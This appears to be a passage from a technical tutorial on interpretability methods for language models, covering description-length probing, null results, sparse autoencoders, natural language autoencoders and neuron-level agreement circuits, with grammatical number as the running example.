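3. Train a probe on everything sent so far, and use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. Repeat until all the labels are sent, and add up the costs.

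If tᵢ is the number of labels sent before step i of the training, the total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probability under the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Take one activation for each of the 1,200 noun forms, keeping the two forms of a noun in the same block. The first 100 labels cost 100 bits. If the probe trained on them gives each correct label in the next 300 a probability of 0.9, those cost 46 bits. If the next probe gives the remaining 800 a probability of 0.98, they cost 23 bits. The total is 169 bits instead of 1,200. A probe that needed 600 examples to become equally accurate would end with a much longer code.

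Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the same part-of-speech task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%): real / control | Online code (thousand bits): real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, before the model has processed any context, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so selectivity was negative. The description length was still much shorter for the real labels, because the probe could learn them from fewer examples. Description length was also stable across ten probe settings, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes for selectivity.

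The alternative is the variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and adds their length to that of the encoded labels. It gave similar results here, with 85 against 470 thousand bits at layer 1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) prefers the online code, citing earlier work in which it gave much tighter estimates of description length. The online code is also easier to set up because it uses an ordinary probe. For grammatical number, where accuracy soon reaches its ceiling, description length is probably the more informative score. It still requires careful data, because labels that follow a spelling rule also compress well.

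### When a probe finds nothing

When a probe performs no better than chance, the information may be absent, or the experiment may have been too small to find it. Hai and Li worked out a threshold for the second possibility. They studied demographic bias, but the statistics apply to any concept with two values.

When there is no signal, the AUC on n test examples, half from each class, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). The true signal has to stand out from this noise. Its size depends on α, the share of examples that carry any information about the label, and on s, the distance between the two class means along the best direction, in standard deviations. For weak signals, the smallest detectable share is

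α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

The constants z₁ and z₂ set the error rates. To allow 5 percent false alarms and 20 percent misses, they are 1.64 and 0.84.

If we have 400 independent test activations, one for each form of the 200 test nouns, and s = 1, then α* = 2.05 × 2.49 / 20, or about 0.26. So if fewer than a quarter of the examples showed whether their noun was singular or plural, even the best linear probe would often find nothing. At α = 0.1 we would need about 2,600 test examples, and halving α to 0.05 would quadruple that.

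When the signal is strong (s above about 6), separating the classes further no longer helps, and the threshold share becomes roughly z₁/√(3n). With 300 examples that is 5 or 6 percent, and at that share the test still misses the signal half the time. Real probes need a larger share than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the best direction is already known. In simulations with known s, probes succeeded half the time at 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share.

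A probe's score can also suggest a signal where there is none. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, re-splitting the same data five times and averaging the scores. When they treated the five results as independent, they falsely detected a signal in 22 to 37 percent of runs instead of the intended 5 percent. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, also widened the spread of chance scores by up to about 30 percent. A single held-out test set avoids both problems.

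A more flexible probe rarely fixes a weak result. Across 72 combinations of model, demographic attribute and α, with 300 examples per combination, the linear probe detected the attribute in 69, an MLP in 53, and a support-vector machine with a curved boundary in 46. The flexible probes lost more by fitting noise than they gained from any nonlinear structure.

A null result is good evidence of absence only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter, and if the same pipeline finds a comparable property known to be present. Even then, it covers only the labels, layers and token positions tested. For example, Hai and Li gave random labels to sentences with no demographic marker, and all 72 tests correctly found no signal. But when they labelled some of the same sentences by the gender stereotype of the occupation mentioned, a linear probe separated them perfectly in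 all six models.

### Comparing the directions of several probes

Comparing the weight vectors of several probes can show how a model relates different concepts. The usual measure is the cosine between two vectors, which is their dot product after each is scaled to length one. A cosine near 1 means that two probes read nearly the same direction. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines near 0.

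Reblitz-Richardson applied this, mainly to OLMo-2 1B, using Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgment rests on six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each concern, a probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. At a middle layer, the six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they were distinct but shared a common component.

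That number needs a comparison, because any six probes that separate loaded from neutral text might point in somewhat similar directions. Six probes built the same way for non-moral concepts (grammatical number, tense, sentiment, grammaticality, register and topic) had an average cosine of 0.013. When all six used one shared pool of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, their average cosine rose to 0.53. The choice of negative examples can therefore create a common direction twice as strong as the one in the moral probes.

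The directions must also be stable. Reblitz-Richardson redrew the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and compared the new direction with the original. The average cosine was above 0.8 in all but one case from layer 6 onwards. It was mostly lower in the first six layers, so the angles there are less reliable.

Two of the study's other results are less informative than they might appear. The six directions span five dimensions, but five is the most this measure can give, and six random vectors reach it too. The study also found no sign of the two groups into which the theory sorts the six concerns, but the test's p-value could never fall below 0.10, because there are only ten ways to split six items into two groups of three.

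I would put more weight on a less prominent finding. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the directions in a 7-billion-parameter model from an independent set of 30 moral scenarios. Each concern's new direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its original direction, whereas the original directions for different concerns had an average cosine of 0.41 with each other by the same method. Thirty scenarios is very few, so some of the mismatch must be noise, but the result suggests that these directions reflect the dataset at least as much as the concept. Before interpreting the angle between the directions for number on nouns and number on pronouns, we should check how closely the noun directions from two different datasets agree.

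### Does the probe read the concept or the coming answer?

Even a selective, stable probe may be detecting something other than its label. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes predicting whether a model's answer is correct, safe or unbiased usually detect how strongly the model favours an answer.

An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If 60 of 100 sampled solutions to a sum give the answer 12, the basin of 12 has a mass of about 0.6. The hypothesis is that one linear direction, shared across questions, ranks each question's possible answers by mass. A model that usually answers correctly puts most mass on correct answers, so a probe trained on correctness labels can score well even if it only measures mass.

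To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained pairs of probes, labeling correct answers as positive for both. They trained one probe on questions where the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one, and the other on questions where it had less. They compared both with a baseline that picks the answer whose text has the highest per-token probability under the model. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the first probe beat the baseline and the second fell below it.

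Another experiment trained probes only on wrong answers, to predict which of two had more mass. On four-choice science questions, these probes picked the correct answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 65 percent for the baseline. Yu and colleagues report a similar reversal for steering, where a vector built to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones that already had more mass.

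A defender of probing could reply that the paired probes show that mass is easy to read and that a probe will use it when the training data tie it to the label. Any strong confound would produce that result. The model might still encode correctness separately, and ruling that out would require probes trained and tested on answers of equal mass. The paper's plots do show correct and wrong answers overlapping as the difference in mass shrinks, but they display only the two directions of greatest variation and could miss a direction with less variation that separates the answers.

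Probability mass does not fully explain the probes' choices either. When a model wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, the probe trained on low-mass correct answers still chose a correct solution for 70.7 percent of 188 test questions, compared with 78.7 percent for its counterpart. If the model usually solves such problems, a probe that had only learned to prefer unlikely answers should have done far worse. The work on attention deficits described earlier also supports this, since its probe often identified the right answer on trials where the model had chosen a wrong one.

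A more philosophical reply is that the probability a model assigns to an answer may be its estimate of whether the answer is correct. The probes trained on wrong answers are also consistent with this, if the more probable wrong answers are the more plausible ones. But this reply concedes much of the objection, because such a probe measures which answers the model assigns high probability and can't independently check whether the model is right.

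The hypothesis concerns judgments about answers, but it also applies to grammatical number, even though the labels for number come from the text. After "The keys on the table", a plural subject and a preference for "are" nearly always occur together, so a probe at the last token could be reading either. Sentences on which the model prefers the wrong verb can separate the two, and they are easiest to find among sentences with an attractor. If the probe's score matches the subject's number in those sentences, the probe is reading more than the model's verb preference. If the score matches the preferred verb instead, the model may have misrepresented the subject's number or the probe may have read the verb preference, and only an intervention can determine which.

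## Finding features without labels

A probe trained on the labels "singular" and "plural" can find only that distinction. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Pythia-70M that seems specific to human plurals, which such a probe could not have found because nobody had labelled nouns that way. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then work out what activates each one. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead turn an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Neither method needs concept labels for training, but labelled examples help researchers pick out the relevant output and check it afterwards.

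### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To separate such mixtures, they trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on 8 billion activations from the model's 512 neurons. The largest autoencoder had 131,072 hidden units, most of which stay at zero for any given input.

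The encoder gives each dictionary entry i a strength,

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where h is the activation, eᵢ a learned vector and bᵢ a learned number. The list of strengths is the sparse code. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction dᵢ per entry, weighted by these strengths, and a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each entry is a candidate feature, and dᵢ is its direction. Training minimises

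‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity in the code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Recovering thousands of strengths from 512 numbers is possible only if nearly all the strengths are zero, as with the three arrows in two dimensions. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, partly because they worried that more powerful algorithms would recover features the model itself cannot access.

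The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, even when its dictionary is perfect. Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength 1, and the dictionary contains exactly that direction, with length 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs a strength of 0.9. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several designs that enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero.

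### Dictionary size and sparsity

No one knows how many features a language model has, so dictionary size and sparsity are partly guesses. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Larger dictionaries gave a lower loss, but many of their entries were dead, meaning they stayed at zero on a sample of 10 million tokens.

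A wrong guess about sparsity can make a method miss most features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of them when it kept 20 feature strengths per input but only 23.4 percent when it kept 50.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions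 with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four still explained about 71 percent of the variance.

It is therefore safer to train dictionaries at several sizes and sparsity levels, and to trust a feature more if it appears in most of them.

### Collecting the features for one concept

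With a trained dictionary, labelled examples can locate the entries that bear on grammatical number.

1. **Rank the features by their response.** For each feature, subtract its average strength on singular training nouns from its average on plural ones, and sort by the size of the difference. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank features this way and keep the top 16 or 128.
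2. **Read what activates them.** Collect passages of ordinary text on which each feature is active, at low strengths as well as high ones, and write a description.
3. **Check the description on fresh text.** Use it to predict where the feature will be active in new sentences, including ones chosen to break it.
4. **Ablate the feature.** Remove it from the activation and measure the change in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

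The ranking favours features that respond to many of the examples. If one plural in twenty refers to humans, a feature with strength 1 on human plurals and 0 elsewhere averages 0.05. Repeating the ranking within subgroups, such as human nouns or irregular plurals, moves such features up the list. Features with directions similar to that of a feature already found are also worth examining, because Templeton and colleagues saw that they usually had related meanings.

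Reading only the examples that activate a feature most strongly makes the feature look more specific than it is. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge but also responded weakly to other bridges and monuments. Language models now write most feature descriptions, and they make mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italy-related examples with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

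Good test cases for a feature that supposedly represents plurals include irregular plurals, singular nouns ending in "s", such as "bus", and verbs like "runs". Another of Kantamneni and colleagues' features detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature was never active on the French phrase. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a few selected examples as weak evidence for a description and correct predictions on unseen text as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires difficult negative examples and a description that doesn't fit similar features equally well.

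To ablate feature i, subtract its contribution and leave everything else alone:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

Setting fᵢ to zero in the code and passing the decoder's output to the next layer removes both the feature and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which could be up to 35 percent of the variance in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. The damage from losing that variance is easy to mistake for an effect of the feature.

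How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared the continuations "sad" and "happy". The features that mattered most for "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The second and third most active features, excluding those active on the start-of-text token, responded to the "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone".

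### What changes as the dictionary grows

Training a larger dictionary on the same model splits features into narrower ones. A single "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

A general feature can also fail to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature covers them, which researchers call absorption. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let p be the plural direction and c a direction for the word "child", perpendicular and both of length 1, so that "children" has the activation p + c. A dictionary with separate entries for p and c reconstructs this activation with two strengths of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an entry along p + c reconstructs it equally well using that entry alone, at a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The plural feature must then stay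 at zero on "children", and the encoder vector p − c achieves this, since its dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The plural feature is therefore active on "keys" and "dogs" but not on "children", although the model encodes the plural in the same way for all three.

Absorption shows up when a probe classifies a word as plural but the plural feature is inactive. The remedy is to compare the directions of the other features active on that word with the probe's difference of means. In the example, the "children" feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the plural direction. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, an inactive feature is therefore no evidence that the information is missing.

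Rarer concepts also get features of their own. Templeton and colleagues looked for dedicated features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all four, whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often the word for it occurred in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

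| Dictionary entries | Dead | Live features | One divided by live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The rule comes from May 2024 work on one design with the penalty described above, so the exact threshold may not hold for newer designs. Plurals are common enough to have a feature in any of these dictionaries, but a rare form like "octopi" might not.

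Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. The model may represent the others by combining broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

All three dictionaries describe the same finished model, so the growth from one San Francisco feature to eleven, and the appearance of rarer concepts, came entirely from the dictionaries. A researcher who used a small dictionary for an early checkpoint and a large one for a late checkpoint would see the same growth even if the model had not changed. Comparisons across checkpoints therefore need the same dictionary size, sparsity and training text. They also need several dictionary training runs per checkpoint, because the features depend heavily on the random starting weights, according to earlier evidence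 cited by Korznikov and colleagues. Crosscoders, which share one dictionary between checkpoints, avoid part of this problem.

### Random baselines

The usual way to score a dictionary is to have a language model describe each feature, then test whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this score depends on the model having learned anything. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A further control gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so repeated tokens no longer shared one.

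In Pythia-6.9B, the description scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was similar too. In the smallest models, however, random weights had lower description scores than trained weights.

An autoencoder can find easily described features even in a random network, probably because text is already sparse (each word is absent from most sentences) and the network preserves much of that structure. For example, it can find a feature for the word "keys" that the network never had to learn. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while with random weights most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

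A high description score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. A feature that separates singular from plural on the 200 unseen test nouns is stronger evidence, because an untrained network, whose random vectors for "keys" and "dogs" have nothing in common, should fail that test. The untrained copy must have random embeddings for this comparison, since trained embeddings may already encode number.

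Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's output. The versions with a frozen encoder or decoder are the more informative baselines, because the 0.8 limit is fairly loose. A vector at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, which is a strong resemblance in a space of over 2,000 dimensions.

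### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If a concept already has labels, an ordinary probe on the model's full activations usually detects it better than a probe on dictionary features. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks and compared the two methods on Gemma-2-9B, using the best-ranked features for the dictionary probes. They also tested small training sets, unbalanced classes and partly wrong labels, where a dictionary of meaningful features might have helped. The dictionary gave no consistent advantage in any of these settings.

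Some earlier results were more favourable to feature probes because of the baseline they used. Feature probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2 percent of tasks when both used only the last token. The share rose to 19.6 percent when only the feature probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also use every token, with learned weights.

Newer results are similar. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.974 for plain probes and about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats earlier ones on a standard benchmark but improves only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. For steering, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, where a difference of means scored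 84.5 on the activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. The two used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

These comparisons all concern labeled concepts. A dictionary is more useful for finding distinctions nobody thought of, including flaws in the data. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested features on telling human text from ChatGPT text, one with an AUC of 0.82 turned out to respond mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe run over a large body of text revealed the same flaw, but a dictionary breaks the difference into several directions to inspect, while a probe provides only one.

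### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of strengths with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, ends at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the explanation and predicts the activation h. Training minimises the average of

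‖h − reconstruction(explanation)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because the step of choosing words can't be differentiated. In the version for open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style.

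An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to guess what a language model would be tracking at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

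For the noun example, we would generate several explanations for the last token of "Today the keys near the table" and of its singular partner, remove the labels, and count how often each set describes a plural subject. We could then change "plural" to "singular" in an explanation, reconstruct an activation from each version, and steer the model with the difference between the two activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, and steering with the resulting vector changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

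The method's main attraction is that it can suggest hypotheses no one had considered. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The method's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

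### How informative the explanations are

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave explanations to a language model that could not see the original text, and asked it about the text's topic, sentiment, tense, grammatical number and other properties. Given explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the language model answered 79 to 86 percent of the questions correctly and picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99 percent of the time.

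Much of this ability may come from the first stage of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning only raised a similar classification score for Opus 4.6 from 83 to 86 percent. They also note that a language model could easily answer such questions from the text itself, so the scores are more useful for comparing autoencoders than for showing that autoencoders reveal anything hidden.

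In a harder test, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text. This suggests that the activations held information the model could not report when asked. However, the verbalizer that wrote the explanations, itself a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, may have inferred some of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation encodes, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do.

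In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score rose during the first 100 steps of training the autoencoder. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind mathematical answers. The number of explanations that mention plurals may therefore depend on how long the autoencoder has trained, which would complicate comparisons between checkpoints, just as dictionary size does.

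### Invented detail

The explanations contain many false statements. For the source text "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", one explanation that Lek and colleagues examined gave the real name variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The theme, a person's real name, was correct, but the details were wrong.

In the four released autoencoders, 76 to 93 percent of claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. That share overstates errors about the model, since an activation may contain a correct inference that the text doesn't state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, while Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims increase in all three models they trained. The two groups used different models and judges, but neither saw the decline one might expect from better reconstruction.

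The training objective is part of the explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a text about kings" for every plural subject and "a text about queens" for every singular one. The reconstructor could learn this code and perfectly recover whether the subject was singular or plural.

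Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes barely harmed reconstruction, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. The tests do not rule out codes carried by false statements, as in the kings and queens example, because a faithful French translation would keep the false statement.

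An explanation can also add true information without raising the reward. Lek and colleagues show that when activations and predictions both have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a given explanation is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all activations that the explanation fits. For example, four equally likely activations pointing left, right, up and down average to zero, so an explanation that fits all four has an error of 2. An explanation that correctly says "horizontal" rules out half of them, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise added to an activation, which rewards such partial information. Explanations remained useful, and unsupported claims increased less than under the original task.

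To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing used a language model in the last 50 training steps to reward claims it could verify from the text and penalise those it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on other tests except for a weaker response to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The reward covers only claims about the text, so claims about the model's internal state still need a separate check.

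For now, the broad theme of an explanation is more trustworthy than its details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. For grammatical number, an explanation that mentions a plural subject gives researchers a reason to train a probe or search a dictionary, and they can then use the minimal pairs to check whether the suggestion was right.

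The amount of computation required is another limit. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and processing each activation means generating hundreds of words. A sparse autoencoder needs little more than one matrix multiplication to encode an activation.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the subject singular or plural?" Its training data pair activations with questions whose answers researchers know from the original text. Unlike a probe, it can answer a new question without retraining, but it still gives information only about what someone asks.

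The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked about a plural subject may produce a plausible guess, whereas a verbalizer that mentions a plural subject unprompted had no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10 percent, and the oracles confidently invented details. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which may have made both problems worse.

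Verbalizers were better starting points for oracles than the original model. However, first training the model to reproduce the words preceding an activation took less compute and often worked about as well. We can measure either kind of oracle's tendency to guess by asking it the same question about activations from an untrained network. Any success on unseen nouns would then have to come from the question or the oracle itself.

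## Reading individual neurons

Researchers can study a model's neurons without training another network. Sparse autoencoders, verbalizers and activation oracles are all extra networks that have to be trained, and each introduces its own errors. By 2023 most of the field had stopped studying neurons one at a time because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups returned to individual neurons and found them much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought.

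### What a gated neuron computes

A neuron in Pythia has one input vector and one output vector. Most newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, and one output vector w. If x is the token's residual stream after normalisation, the neuron's activation is a single number,

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

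and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to somewhere between −0.28 and 0.

| Gate: g · x | SiLU of the gate | Up: u · x | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron fires strongly only when the gate is open (g · x is well above zero) and u · x is far from zero. The sign of u · x then determines whether the neuron adds a positive multiple of w or of −w. These have opposite effects, so researchers usually study the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles. The vector w is fixed after training, so the neuron changes the residual stream along the same line whatever text made it fire.

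A neuron's output can make more sense than the list of texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the writer is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its output vector w, and reading w alone would suggest the reverse of its effect.

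### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Shone and Dunlap list three problems with reading individual neurons: a single neuron could respond to unrelated inputs, automated descriptions of neurons fitted poorly, and descriptions changed with the dataset. Representations also seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

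Some early attempts to interpret individual neurons scored poorly. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year had a language model write the descriptions and found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and now blames weak tools and early models for much of the apparent disorder.

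In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reported that these descriptions scored about as highly as a human expert's on automated metrics. But the descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, and the one for the "John" neuron does not mention John.

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still started from the assumption that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*).

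### Agreement circuits made of neurons

The most relevant evidence for grammatical number comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, and whether fewer sparse autoencoder features could do the same. A circuit here is a small set of neurons or features that accounts for a behaviour.

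They used four sentence templates, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". Each sentence had a partner with the other number. For each template they chose units on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. The measure m was the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average over the dataset and computed

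faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with all units averaged) / (m of the full model − m with all units averaged)

Suppose m is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every unit set to its average value, and 3.65 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and leaving the rest alone, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

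About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests, and neurons were about as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Two changes from earlier work produced this result. The first was to use the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the whole MLP block, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. No such function acts on the separate entries of the block's output.

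The other change was a better way of ranking neurons, called RelP. The score of a neuron is

(activation on the original − activation on the partner) × (change in m per unit of activation)

Calculating the second factor exactly takes a lot of compute because the network is nonlinear. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of SiLU as constants for each sentence, and halves the gradient wherever two varying quantities are multiplied. It can then score every neuron in one backward pass, whereas the older method needed ten passes in this experiment and ranked neurons less well. The approximation affects only the ranking, because the final tests used the original model.

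The experiment averaged only the MLP neurons. The attention heads that carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb still ran, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The circuit's small size also doesn't show that each neuron has only one function. A neuron that responds to both plurals and Korean text could belong to this circuit, and tests on English agreement sentences would not reveal its response to Korean.

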